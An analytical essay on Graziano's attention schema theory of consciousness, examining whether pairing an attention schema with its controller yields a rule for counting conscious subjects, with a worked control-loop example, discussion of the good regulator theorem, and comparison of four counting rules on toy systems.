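# Counting subjects with attention schema theory: whether the pairing of schema and controller supplies a rule

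## What attention schema theory says, and what it leaves open about number

Attention schema theory is a theory of consciousness that Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton University, has developed with colleagues since 2011. Its central claim is that a brain takes itself to be aware because it holds a simplified model of its own attention. According to the theory, the brain has this model because it helps control attention. Awareness is then something a brain attributes to itself, and neuroscientists can hope to explain that attribution much as they explain a person's sense of where her arm is.

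Attention schema theory gives conditions under which a system will claim to be aware, but no rule for how many aware subjects the system contains. The omission is usually harmless, since most people have one body, one brain and one voice that says "I". But it matters for patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, for twins who share brain tissue, and for animals such as the octopus, whose arms work partly on their own.

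### Attention and the sketch of it

A brain receives far more information than it can process in depth. In a recent essay, *For both consciousness and AI, attention is all you need*, Graziano estimates that the visual system focuses on less than a millionth of visual detail at any moment. Signals compete for the limited processing, and Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, call this whole competition "attention". It begins in the circuitry of the eye and continues at every later stage. A bright flash may win because its signal is strong. The brain's current goals can also influence the outcome through a mechanism called the controller, which sends signals that boost some representations and suppress others. A brain attends to something when the representation of that thing wins and so gains more influence over decisions, movement and memory.

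Graziano (2019) points out in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* that attention in this sense can spread and divide, and that a person who thinks she is attending only to A while remaining aware of B, C and D is probably attending to all four to some degree. We therefore cannot count subjects by counting the things they attend to.

Attention schema theory adds that the brain also models this competition. To describe the model, Graziano starts with a textbook account of attention and removes the neurons and synapses, then the pathways through the cortex, then psychologists' technical distinctions. What remains is the attention schema, which describes an amorphous something inside me that can take hold of an apple or a thought, make it vivid, and let me react to it and remember it. The schema omits the machinery because the brain has no use for those details. Similarly, the body schema,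 the model of posture and layout that guides movement, omits the points where muscles attach.

The philosopher François Kammerer raised a difficulty about the omission. If the schema merely leaves out what attention is made of, people should think consciousness has a weight and hardness they have yet to discover. Many insist instead that it has none. Graziano replies by comparing awareness to a tap on the shoulder. The brain's model of the tap contains nothing about taste, yet nobody thinks the tap is missing a taste, because taste simply does not apply to it. He suggests that physical properties likewise do not apply to awareness. The comparison makes the intuition intelligible, but it does not quite explain why people assert so firmly that the mind is immaterial, when few would bother to assert that a touch has no taste.

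The only physical property of attention that the schema keeps is its location, roughly inside the person. That location implies an owner, but the number of subjects can't be inferred from what the schema depicts. Two schemas in one skull could each depict a single mind there, and each would be wrong about the total.

### The apple

Graziano and Webb explain how the schema leads to a judgment with the case of a person looking at an apple. They compare two brains. In the simpler one, the apple's representation has won the competition, so the brain can process shape, colour and motion accurately. It has no basis for concluding that it is aware of the apple. ("Conclude" carries little weight in this literature: a brain concludes something when it holds information that can drive a belief or a report to that effect.)

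The other brain also represents the apple visually (V). In addition, it has a self-model (S), which describes the person's body and mind, and an attention schema (A), which describes how that self is related to the apple. V supports the report "the apple is red", and S supports statements about the body, but neither contains information about awareness. A supplies this information by describing a mental possession of the apple that enables its possessor to act. The brain must then bind the three components into one representation, S+A+V, that spans several of its regions. It then has the information it needs to report "I am aware of the apple".

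Binding alone would not be enough for awareness. Graziano and Webb draw a comparison with colour, where linking information across the visual system does not yield a perception of red unless some part of the system has first computed colour. In the same way, a brain could integrate any amount of information about apples and never conclude that it is aware of one. If a brain mistakenly attached A to a representation receiving no attention, the theory would allow that as awareness without attention, although they think this unlikely and doubt that the person could report it.

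The example has one self-model, one attention schema and one bound whole, so it cannot show which of them fixes the number of subjects. Adding a pear doesn't change this, because one self would then be attending to two fruits. The example also leaves open whether there would be one subject or two if a second attention schema, describing a separate competition, were attached to the same self-model.

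### Two jobs for one model

One of the schema's two jobs in the theory is to help control attention. Engineers know that a complicated system is easier to regulate with a simple model of it, and Graziano and Webb apply this principle to the brain. Salient events keep pulling attention off course, much as a shove displaces an arm, and a controller with information about where attention is can correct for the pull.

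The schema's other job is to inform the judgment "I am aware". Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, gives the example of Bob, who says that there is an apple in front of him and that he has an experience of it. Attention enhances the apple's representation. An automatic model describes that attention and informs networks for higher cognition, which drive the networks for speech. Graziano states in a commentary on a rival theory that information that comes out of a brain must have been in that brain, so Bob could not make the second claim without some such model. The path from the schema to the judgment or report can be called the read-out. The review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* combines the two jobs in one description: the schema controls attention, and the subject can also look into it whenever a report of awareness is required.

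Graziano and Webb say the model has other uses. A dieter who knows how attention works stays away from the dessert tray, and a tourist on safari who notices a lion's attention gets back into the car. But the attention schema that matters for counting is a model of the system's own attention, so a person who follows the gaze of ten others does not become eleven subjects.

In a healthy person, one attention schema both helps control attention and informs the judgment "I am aware", so we don't have to choose which job determines the number of subjects. The choice matters when a single schema serves two separate controllers but feeds only one read-out. There is a case for two subjects if control is what makes a schema somebody's schema, but there is only one if the judgment matters. If a single control loop instead feeds two independent read-outs, each able to produce its own "I am aware", counting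 by control suggests one subject and counting by judgment suggests two.

Graziano does not clearly choose between the schema's two jobs, controlling attention and supplying the brain's claims about experience. He and Webb treat the model's usefulness as central to the theory, which favours control. Yet his 2019 paper does not include control among the conditions under which a brain ought to claim experience. The brain must use attention, build a simplified model of it, and make claims about itself from the information in that model. Control explains why evolution would have produced the model, but on this formulation the claim needs only the model and the read-out.

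### Two senses of "subject"

Counting subjects also requires a definition of a subject. In *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) define a subject as a bundle of experiences. Their example is Marcel, who sips tea with cake crumbs in it and thinks back to his childhood. The warmth, the taste and the memory belong to one field of consciousness; there is something it is like to have them together. If experiences A, B and C are each unified with the others in this way, they make one subject. If a further experience D is unified with nothing else, it makes a subject by itself. Schwitzgebel and Nelson do not claim that these subjects are the same things as persons, bodies or cognitive systems. They choose the narrow definition because it isolates the phenomenon they are interested in, and they use it to argue that the number of subjects need not be a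 determinate whole number.

In another sense, the one that fits Graziano's vocabulary, a subject is a system that attributes awareness to itself. In *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness*, he presents the internal model of attention as the step that first allowed a brain "to attribute to itself that it has a mind". Whether something is a subject in this sense depends on what information it holds and how it uses that information.

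The theory applies most directly to this second sense. By "consciousness", Graziano (2022) means the property of experience itself, not the particular items that people experience. But he sets out to explain why people say they have that property. In the 2019 paper, he writes that the theory does not explain how a brain generates subjective experience and does not easily pin down what awareness is. He calls it an engineering theory. In the 2024 paper, he goes further and dismisses as poorly formulated the question of where consciousness resides in the chain from attention to speech, which is like asking which part of a car contains its driving.

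The two senses can yield different totals. Illusionism is the view that consciousness is not what it seems to be, and Schwitzgebel and Nelson note that one might read Daniel Dennett's version as implying that there are never any conscious subjects. On that reading, a room with six people in it contains six systems that attribute awareness to themselves but no bundles of experience. Graziano accepts that his theory can be grouped with illusionist ones, but he prefers the word "caricature" because the brain's picture distorts something real, namely attention. It is therefore unclear whether he must answer "none". But inferring the number of bundles from the number of self-attributing systems requires an extra premise, that the two match one to one, and attention schema theory does not supply it.

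### A condition is not yet a count

Using the second sense, we could try to count subjects by adding up everything that meets Graziano's conditions. But those conditions are about "a brain" or "a creature", so they assume that someone has already divided the world into brains or creatures. Where that division is in doubt, as with twins who share brain tissue, we can't apply the conditions until we have settled the number by other means.

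Attention schema theory has no clause about boundaries, which leaves a gap even in an ordinary case. Suppose a man's brain contains an attention schema and makes claims based on it. The same is true of his brain together with his spinal cord, of his whole body, and of his brain minus a few cells that play no part in any of this. Read literally, the theory's conditions hold of all these overlapping things, yet nobody supposes that there are dozens of claimants. Nor does a room become a third claimant because two people in it each have a schema. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's definition avoids this kind of multiplication by requiring bundles to be *maximal*, so that a part of a unified field does not count as another subject.

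Schwitzgebel and Nelson find the number of subjects similarly open on several other theories, including higher-order theories, which hold that a mental state is conscious when the right sort of further representation is about it. They observe that several higher-order systems might target the same lower-order state, or partly overlapping sets of states, and then send their outputs to different places. The worry applies directly to attention schema theory, since Graziano describes it as a version of higher-order theory in which the model of attention is the higher-order representation.

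### Graziano on copied minds

Graziano probably comes nearest to counting subjects in his writing on mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a mind to a computer by scanning the brain and simulating it. In a 2013 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, quoted in the blog post *Virtual afterlives will transform humanity* (2013), he already writes of "a second you". He discusses the topic more fully in *What happens if your mind lives for ever on the internet?* (2019), an essay for *The Guardian* that the Taipei Times (2019) reprinted.

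In that essay, a customer pays for a scan and goes home feeling cheated because he is still mortal. The simulation wakes in a virtual apartment, remembers swiping the credit card, decides the money was well spent, and telephones the man at home. Graziano calls the two "Bio You" and "Sim You" and pictures their history as the letter Y. The stem is the life before the scan, and the two branches, "each one equally and legitimately you", accumulate different experiences after it. A further scan would add another branch. He describes the result as "a hyper you with two or more branches" rather than a single you. He also calls Bio You and Sim You two fully functional instances of you, who compete in one social and economic world.

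So in the essay Graziano counts two instances and, in a manner of speaking, one branching person who comprises them. He doesn't use the attention schema to reach either count. He separates the branches by their histories after the scan, and he addresses the puzzle of identity over time, that is, which of the later individuals continues the earlier one. PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, the page for a podcast interview with him, likewise lists his "branching problem" under personal identity and describes it as a problem about two copies with equal claim to be the original.

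The subjects in this case are also easy to count. One copy runs on a brain and the other on a computer, each is complete, and only a telephone line links them. If the simulation works as Graziano stipulates, each copy will have its own attention, schema and controller, and almost any way of counting will give two. Ways of counting begin to give different answers when copies share parts or when one lacks a part, and the essay does not consider either possibility.

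### What a counting rule must deliver

A counting rule is a principle that can be applied to any system, including one whose division into individuals is in doubt. It has to give either the number of subjects or a reason why there is no definite number. It also has to draw a boundary around each subject, because two people can agree that a system contains two subjects and still disagree about which memories, senses or parts of the tissue belong to each. If a rule gives the right total but draws the wrong boundaries, the total is right only by luck.

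Attention schema theory suggests one possible unit for counting subjects, an attention schema together with the controller that uses it, though Graziano does not propose counting by such pairs. The hardest cases for a rule based on pairs are those in which one part exists without the other. The simpler of Graziano and Webb's two brains attends to its apple without a schema, and it could also have a controller that steers its attention towards a goal. One can also imagine a schema that informs reports of awareness but that no controller uses. The rule would have to specify whether each of these is a subject and, if not, whether it belongs to another subject or to none.

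## How the schema and the controller work together

To keep attention on a goal, the controller has to correct for distractions, and it relies on the schema for information about them. In *Understanding Consciousness by Building It*, Graziano and Webb describe the parts of a machine that would claim to be aware, but they don't specify in detail how the parts connect. The cycle described here arranges in one sequence several points that Graziano makes separately, some with Webb and some alone.

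### One turn of the loop

Suppose a woman is reading a book and wants to finish a paragraph. To do so, she needs the words on the page to win the competition for processing. Her attention schema represents part of her attention as still on a conversation from an hour ago. The controller uses this information to send a signal that boosts the representation of the words and suppresses the memory, and her attention shifts to the page.

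Then the phone lights up. The representation of the phone gains strength whatever her goal is, so her attention moves without a command from the controller. If evidence of the change reaches the schema, the schema describes her attention as partly on the phone. The controller can then compare that description with the goal and suppress the representation of the phone.

In this example, the schema describes attention, while the phone's shape and brightness belong to the visual system's model of the phone. In *Consciousness and the attention schema*, Graziano (2020) lists questions that an attention schema might answer. Did something attract attention, or did the brain direct it? How fast is attention moving, and how wide and intense is it? Is a distractor drawing it away from the target? What is it likely to do to memory, decisions and movement? The reader's brain needs only a few of these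 answers to return her attention to her paragraph.

The schema can change by predicting what a steering signal will do before any evidence arrives, or by taking in evidence of what actually happened. In a 2017 paper on engineering artificial consciousness, Graziano writes that control models in general partly monitor the present state of what they control and partly predict its states in the near future. For the arm, the evidence comes from vision and from sensors in the body. Graziano and Webb give no comparable list for attention, so the theory doesn't specify which signals update the schema when attention moves.

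### The loop in numbers

A small calculation shows why the evidence matters. It is only an illustration, and real attention has many more dimensions than one. Let attention sit at position *a* on a line, let *m* be the schema's estimate of that position, and let the target be 10. On each move the controller shifts attention by

u = 0.5(10 − m),

which is half the distance that remains according to the schema. The controller has no access to *a* except through *m*.

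Attention and the schema's estimate of it, *m*, both start at 0, so the first command is 5. The schema predicts the command's effect, and *m* goes to 5. But a distractor adds 4, which puts attention at 9. What happens next depends on whether the schema registers the disturbance.

| After move | m, registered | a, registered | m, not registered | a, not registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
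| 2 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 9.75 | 9.75 | 8.75 | 12.75 |
| 4 | 9.875 | 9.875 | 9.375 | 13.375 |
| Eventually | 10 | 10 | 10 | 14 |

If the schema registers the disturbance, the next command is 0.5, and attention settles at 10. If it does not, the controller acts as though attention were still at 5 and sends a command of 2.5. Attention overshoots the target, and the controller keeps pushing it further because *m* is still below 10. Every command moves *a* and *m* by the same amount, so they stay 4 apart. The controller stops when *m* reaches 10, with attention at 14.

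Graziano and Webb compare this problem to balancing a stick on your hand with your eyes closed while someone nudges it. They think it occurs whenever a faint stimulus draws a person's attention without her being aware of it, because the schema has failed to update and the controller cannot compensate for a pull that the schema does not represent.

The example does not show that a separate schema is necessary, though. When the schema registers everything, *m* always equals *a*, so a controller wired directly to attention, with u = 0.5(10 − a), would make the same moves. A separate estimate becomes useful when evidence is late or incomplete. If there is no distractor but each reading of attention arrives one move late, a controller that relies on the old reading repeats corrections it has already made, and attention goes to 5, 10 and then 12.5 before it comes back. If a schema adds the latest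 command to the old reading, attention goes to 5, 7.5 and 8.75 without overshooting. When the distractor is present again, the late evidence causes one bad move, to 11.5, after which attention returns towards 10. Graziano and Webb note that the brain has to update its models several times a second or faster, so even short delays in its signals could matter.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Engineers claim that a good controller contains a model of what it controls, which is a stronger claim than that a model is useful. Graziano cites Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), among others, for this principle. If we read their theorem to mean that every good controller of attention must have an attention schema, then any controller without a schema would be a bad one, and we could count schemas by counting good controllers.

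Conant and Ashby's set-up has a system, a regulator and a set of disturbances. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The disturbances include the bird's angle of flight, the wind and the light. The system is everything about the bird and the gun that lies outside the hunter's brain, and the regulator is the relevant part of his brain. A rule ψ determines the outcome *z*, such as a hit or a miss, from an event *s* in the system and a response *r* from the regulator, so that z = ψ(r, s).

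They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes this quantity as small as it can be. The proof describes a regulator by the probabilities p(r | s) with which it gives each response to each event, and it takes the frequencies of the events as fixed.

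All the responses that an optimal regulator gives to one event must lead to the same outcome. If two responses to an event *s* led to different outcomes, we could shift a little probability towards the response whose outcome is more common overall. That would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower the entropy, but an optimal regulator's entropy is already minimal. We can therefore keep one response to each event and drop the others without changing the results. This leaves a function *h* that assigns one response to each event, which is the simplest optimal regulator. Conant and Ashby call it a model of the system because its actions are the system's events translated through *h*.

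For attention, *h* might assign "push right" to "drifted left", "push left" to "drifted right", and "do nothing" to "on target". That is all the theorem requires of a model, which is less than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may be equally successful without being models in this sense, though they would be "unnecessarily complex". The function can also discard nearly everything about the system, because the proof lets *h* assign the same response to many events. If one response worked for every event, a regulator that always gave that response would count as a model. The paper's abstract nevertheless refers to isomorphism, which normally means a one-to-one match of structure, and *Bayesian theories of consciousness* repeats that wording.

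Low entropy also means that the results are consistent, though they may still be off target. If the distractor in the numerical loop adds 4 every time and the schema never registers it, attention always ends at 14. The entropy of those final positions is zero, as it would be if attention always ended at 10.

The theorem's most important limit for attention schema theory is that, as Conant and Ashby point out, its proof does not mention the regulator's inputs. In the loop, the schema contributes to control only by giving the controller information about attention. A controller that reads *a* directly and one that reads an accurate *m* respond identically to the same states, so the theorem applies equally to both. It therefore does not establish that a separate model exists that other processes can read.

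Conant and Ashby also describe a kind of regulation that could work without information about the state of attention. A cow's brain generates heat when its blood cools, but its skin can sense cold air earlier, so the cow can start warming itself before its blood cools. They call heating that starts only after the blood cools error-controlled, and regard it as inferior because some variation in the outcome always remains. The reader with the phone corrects an error, since her attention has already moved. A brain could instead detect the flash and suppress it before attention moved, and its controller would then need information about flashes. But distractors vary endlessly, and a brain that tracks attention can correct for a pull whatever caused it. That makes an attention schema convenient, which is a good reason to expect one but not a proof.

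### Newer versions of the theorem

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which develops its own regulator theorem, reports complaints that the 1970 paper defines "model" and "goodness" loosely and that its proof does not clearly establish its main claim. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) is inspired by the 1970 paper but considers its premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

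In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) agree that Conant and Ashby did not prove the claim in their title. They add that researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their own theorem covers every good regulator, but they define having a model differently.

In Virgo and colleagues' set-up, an agent acts on an environment and receives sensor readings from it. An observer chooses which combined states of agent and environment count as success, and these states form the "good set". The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty region that the combined system never leaves once inside. For each of the agent's internal states, the observer can then assign the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states that accompany that internal state within the region. Virgo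 and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings, and imply that the agent's goal always remains satisfied. In this sense, an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment.

The numerical loop shows that a system can have a model in this sense even if it would never notice a distraction. Suppose the schema receives no evidence, and attention counts as successful when it lies between 9 and 11. If *a* and *m* are equal and in that range, they stay that way as long as nothing disturbs them. The controller is therefore a good regulator by this definition, and an observer can credit it with the belief that attention is at *m*. A distractor that separates *a* from *m* takes the system out of the region, so the guarantee no longer applies.

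Virgo and colleagues accept that some of the models are trivial. A doorstop does its job by existing, and under the theorem it counts as having one belief, which never changes. They place many systems of interest between the doorstop and a detective who interviews witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose beliefs change with every clue. An attention schema that registers distractions would be closer to the detective, but the theorem doesn't require a controller to have that kind of schema.

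This theorem cannot supply a count either. To apply it, an observer must choose which system to treat as the agent and where to draw its boundary. The observer could treat a person's whole brain as one agent or each hemisphere as an agent, and the theorem could assign models either way. Virgo and colleagues suggest that one might remove the need for an observer to choose by studying every possible division, scoring the divisions, or giving priority to biological self-maintenance. Until someone does this successfully, the number of models depends partly on the boundary the observer chose.

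*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) objects to a different inference, from having a model to being conscious. It accepts that regulation requires an internal model and says that a thermostat has one in the relevant sense, yet nobody concludes that a thermostat is conscious. Graziano could agree, since he ties awareness to a model of attention in particular. But if any regulator's model counted, a thermostat-like device that regulated a competition among signals would have an attention schema, so the theory needs a narrower notion of a model.

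### Models in the wiring and models that describe

A model is implicit if a controller's responses suit the system it controls but no part of the controller tracks the system's state. It is explicit if the controller has some state, such as *m*, that represents the system's state and that other processes could use. An explicit model in this sense need not be something anyone thinks about. Graziano uses the word differently when he says that the model of attention is not an explicit or volitional thought. He means that it is not something a person deliberately has in mind.

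Graziano and Webb illustrate a similar contrast with reaching. A brain could try various muscle forces and reinforce the ones that worked. With enough practice, its commands would suit the arm's mechanics, even if nothing in the brain described where the arm was. Or it could compute a model of the arm's current position and how muscle forces move it. They stress that this second kind of model describes a present condition and doesn't only prescribe how to reach a goal. The visual model of a coffee cup, for instance, can help someone grasp the cup, reach past it without knocking it over, or toss a penny into it.

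The theory needs an explicit model of attention to explain the judgment "I am aware". Its imagined machine answers questions by searching its internal models, and it would find nothing about attention if the only model of attention were implicit in the controller's wiring. In his 2017 paper, Graziano also rules out having the machine play a recorded message that says "I am aware of the apple". He requires a rich, descriptive model, beneath the level of language but accessible to cognition, so that the machine can answer further questions consistently.

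The brain's blood supply shows that regulation does not guarantee such a model. Blood vessels in the brain widen and narrow to keep the supply fairly steady, so an observer could attribute a model to that mechanism under Virgo and colleagues' definition. Yet Graziano uses the pattern of blood flow as his example of something in the brain that people cannot introspect. He says that, as far as anyone knows, the brain builds no model to monitor it, and people have to learn about it from science.

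The division between implicit and explicit is not sharp. Many thermostats contain a metal strip that bends with the temperature, and the bend represents the temperature. A wire that carried *a* to a controller would likewise carry a very thin description of attention. Graziano asks for a *rich* description but does not specify how rich.

In artificial networks, the difference between schema and controller can blur. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) describes earlier agents whose designers hard-wired a schema to encode the location and extent of an attentional spotlight. It contrasts them with networks in which something like a schema emerges when control of attention requires it, but contains only hints about the state of attention. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), attention is one mechanism and its "internal control" is a separate recurrent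 network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. The paper describes this internal control as the descriptive and predictive model of attention, so one network is both schema and controller. A schema and its controller therefore need not be separate components, but when they are the same network, we need some way to tell whether it contains a description that a read-out could use.

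The same choice arises in Bayesian accounts, which hold that a brain directs attention by adjusting how reliable it takes different signals to be. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* allows that a brain might model this reliability directly, as a set of expectations, or indirectly, in the settings of a broader model. Either could support control, but only the direct version clearly provides something to report.

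*Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) identifies the remaining gap in Graziano's argument, which shows why a model would help with control but not yet why the model's contents should produce everything we want a theory of awareness to explain. This seems right about the engineering argument, which supports a model of some kind, whereas the theory's account of what people say about themselves requires an explicit one. A rule that also counted implicit models would count controllers whose brains lacked the information needed to claim awareness.

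### What ties a schema to one attention

If a system contains more than one competition for processing, we need to know which of them a given schema describes. To find a schema, Graziano suggests looking for something that usually varies with attention but can sometimes vary independently of it. This method works well when there is only one attention. But two hemispheres that receive the same scene might attend to the same things most of the time, and a schema in either one would then vary with the attention of both.

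The causal connections in the loop give a better answer. Evidence of attention updates the schema, and the controller uses the schema to steer attention. Both connections follow from the role Graziano and Webb give the schema, though they do not offer them as a test of which attention a schema belongs to. In principle, an experimenter could disturb one attention while holding the other constant and see whether the schema changed, or alter the schema and see which attention shifted.

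Both connections have to involve the same attention. Suppose *m* follows a first attention, which is already at 10, while the controller uses *m* to steer a second attention, which is at 3. The command is 0.5(10 − 10) = 0, so the second attention stays at 3 even though the schema is perfectly accurate about the first.

A model can also have one connection without the other. Farrell and Ziman (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that agents with an attention schema were better at categorising the attention of other agents. An agent doing this takes in evidence about another agent's attention without steering it. The unregistered case in the numerical loop is the reverse, because the controller still steers by *m* after the evidence stops arriving.

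An attention schema that misses a single distraction should still count as a schema of the attention it models. Graziano and Webb expect such errors, like those the body schema sometimes makes about the arm. The updating connection must therefore be a capacity that normally works but can sometimes fail. The theory does not settle how often it can fail before the connection is lost.

Pointing is a harder case because both connections seem to be present. A father follows his daughter's gaze, sees that she has missed a heron, and points to it. Evidence of her attention updates his model, and he uses the model to redirect her attention. We could reply that his finger only adds a stimulus to the competition in her brain, much as the phone did for the reader, whereas her own controller biases the competition from within. That reply excludes the father, but people also manage their own attention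 from outside. If the reader turned her phone face down, she would be using her own attention schema to steer her attention by changing what was on the table.

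## Four counting rules the theory could support

Causal connections can identify the attention that a schema describes, but we still have to decide what to count. A brain that steers its attention with a schema contains the schema, a controller and the loop that joins them. It also uses the schema to represent someone who is attending. An ordinary adult presumably has one of each, so counting any of them gives the right total. Attention schema theory lends some support to all four ways of counting, but they can give different totals when a system has unequal numbers of schemas and controllers.

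### What each rule counts

Under the schema rule, there is one subject for each attention schema. The rule rests on the theory's claim that people judge themselves to be aware because of information in the schema. Graziano and Webb write that a creature with an attention schema "should be a creature that concludes it is aware", and they don't mention a controller there. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI systems for consciousness, likewise lists only two things an AI would need on this theory, an attention mechanism and a descriptive model of it.

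Under the controller rule, there is one subject for each mechanism that steers attention towards a goal. This rule rests on the claim that awareness helps with control, and Graziano and Webb call awareness "part of the control machinery for attention". They specify that this part is the internal model, and they expect attention to continue without awareness, though with poorer control. A controller can therefore operate in a brain that is unaware of what it is attending to, so the theory gives us little reason to count controllers by themselves.

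Graziano and Webb separate a model of where attention is now from the choice of what to do about it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) merges the two by describing the schema as itself a "higher level controller", which monitors attention and adapts it to the organism's needs. If that were right, every schema would come with a controller.

Under the pair rule, a schema and the controller that uses it together count as one subject. The rule rests on the claim that the schema exists to help control attention, and so normally works with the controller as one loop.

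The self rule counts the selves that a brain depicts as aware. It is based on the S in S+A+V, because a brain that concludes "I am aware of the apple" attributes awareness to the agent that S describes. An illusionist might like this rule, because if awareness exists only as something that brains depict, perhaps the selves that have it also exist only as depictions.

Brains depict awareness in others as well as in themselves, which is a problem for counting. *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, a review of the field, quotes an early claim by Graziano and Sabine Kastner that the same machinery computes information about other people's awareness and about one's own. Graziano and Webb extend the idea to religion, in which people attribute awareness to non-physical beings. Depicting another mind does not add a subject, just as following someone's gaze does not, so the self rule must apply only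 to the self that a brain depicts as its own.

Even then, the depiction can be wrong about number. Schwitzgebel and Nelson consider a system that is indeterminate between one subject and several. They suggest that its experience of red might be indeterminate between "I, myself, am seeing red" and "We, ourselves, are seeing red", or that its "I" might be false. If an "I" can be false in this way, we can't use it to count subjects.

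The self rule must also cover the case where two schemas depict the same body as their owner. This case has one depicted self but two depictions of it, and counting the depictions would amount to counting schemas.

### Deriving the pair rule

Graziano does not state the pair rule, but his claims suggest an argument for it:

1. A subject is whatever attributes awareness to itself.
2. A system attributes awareness to itself by drawing on an attention schema.
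3. An attention schema is a model of the attention that updates it and that it helps to steer.
4. So there is one subject for each distinct pair of schema and controller.

Premise 1 fits the point at which Graziano thinks his explanation is complete, the step where "the machine claims that it has subjective awareness" (*The Attention Schema Theory of Consciousness*, 2018). Several commentators, including the philosopher David Rosenthal, have objected that this explains how a machine thinks and says it is conscious but not how a brain actually is conscious. Graziano lists this first among the objections he answers in a 2020 reply. Even if the commentators are right, premise 1 is a legitimate choice about what to count, though a less interesting one.

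The premise also needs a small change, because a woman absorbed in a film may go an hour without judging that she is aware of anything and still be a subject the whole time. "Attributes" must therefore mean "is able to attribute", which is to say that the system has the information and a read-out that could use it.

Premise 2 is false if every sentence with the right words counts as an attribution. Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, note that current AI models frequently claim to be conscious. They ask whether such claims refer to stable internal variables that a model uses to regulate its own processing, or are fluent completions drawn from its training data. Such a completion would be a claim to awareness that no schema produced. We can exclude it by accepting only attributions that come from a description of the system's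 own attention. This makes premise 2 partly a definition, but Graziano already needs a similar restriction to exclude a machine that plays a recorded message.

The schema is also not the only source of such attributions. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* points out that a report of an inner state also depends on memory, categorisation, decision and language. For example, a man who says he was aware of a song yesterday is relying on memory as well as the schema. Premise 2 should be only that the schema supplies something the attribution needs.

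These two premises support the schema rule without mentioning control, but they don't quite entail it. We also have to assume that each system that attributes awareness to itself draws on one schema and that each schema serves one such system. If a single speech system consulted two schemas and said "I am aware" based on either, premise 1 would suggest one subject and the schema rule would give two. The pair rule needs the same kind of assumption, so this gap is no reason to prefer one rule over the other.

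Premise 3 introduces the controller, because a schema can help to steer attention only if something uses it to do so. The premise is a reasonable summary of the schema's normal role, but it may be too strong as a definition. Graziano and Webb mention other uses for a schema, including predicting one's own behaviour. A model used only for that would follow attention without helping to steer it. If such a model would still be an attention schema, premise 3 is false as stated.

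Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because premise 3 is about what a schema is for, and the conclusion is about what a subject is made of. A piece of metal is a key because of the locks it can open, and we could even refuse to call it a key unless such a lock existed. Yet a master key that opens ten locks is one key, although it belongs to ten key-lock pairs. Similarly, a schema might need a controller to count as a schema, but it would not follow that we should count the two together.

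The pair rule needs a further premise, that whatever makes a schema a model of attention is also part of the subject. One could defend this premise by arguing that "I am aware" would not be about anything if the schema had no working connection to attention. That seems plausible, but it supports requiring a schema to belong to a loop before we count it, rather than counting the loops themselves.

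A better defence of the pair rule appeals to boundaries. A counting rule has to specify which parts belong to each subject, and a schema alone makes a very small subject, with no senses or goals. The pair rule would at least include the controller that pursues the goals. This is a real advantage, but we could get it more simply by counting schemas and then using the loops to decide what belongs with each one. The boundary argument therefore supports including the controller in the subject, but not using it to determine how many subjects there are.

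### Four toy systems

The rules are easier to compare on systems small enough to specify completely. Suppose that each system has one attention and that every schema receives evidence about it, depicts one self and feeds one read-out. The rules then give these numbers of subjects:

| Toy system | Schema rule | Controller rule | Pair rule | Self rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema with controller | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
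| One schema serving two controllers | 1 | 2 | 2, or 1 if sharing a schema makes them one pair | 1 |
| Schema alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Controller alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pair rule and the schema rule both exclude a bare controller, which has no information about awareness and could not claim to have it. The case for counting pairs rather than schemas therefore has to come from the second and third rows.

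The case of the schema alone is difficult for the pair rule. By stipulation, this system has a description of its own attention and can use it to report "I am aware of the apple". It therefore meets the definition of a subject in premise 1, but the pair rule gives a count of zero. A defender could reply that a model that controls nothing is not an attention schema, as premise 3 implies, and that its reports are therefore not real attributions of awareness. This reply makes the rule consistent, but the count of zero then depends entirely on premise 3.

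The system with two controllers is less damaging because the pair rule does not yet settle whether it contains one pair or two. That depends on how we treat shared parts. Under the schema rule, there is one subject however many controllers we add.

The self rule gives the same numbers as the schema rule throughout the table only because each schema there depicts one self. If the lone schema instead depicted two owners of one attention, the self rule would give two and the schema rule would still give one. The report would change from "I am aware" to "we are aware", but the number of systems producing it would stay the same.

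Researchers have built something close to the first and last rows. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* compares agents with and without an attention schema on a task that required them to track a ball in a noisy environment and catch it with a paddle. The agents didn't have to report anything, so the comparison bears on whether a schema helps with control. We can't tell from it whether either agent is a subject in the sense of premise 1, since that would require a read-out.

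### An indicator that mentions control

A widely used summary of attention schema theory does mention control. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, lists "indicator properties", features that various theories associate with consciousness and that researchers could look for in an AI system. The indicator for attention schema theory is "a predictive model representing and enabling control over the current state of attention". *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) reprints the list.

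The indicator describes a model that both represents attention and enables control, so it doesn't support the pair rule, although it may sound as if it does. If one such model served two controllers, still only one thing would fit the description.

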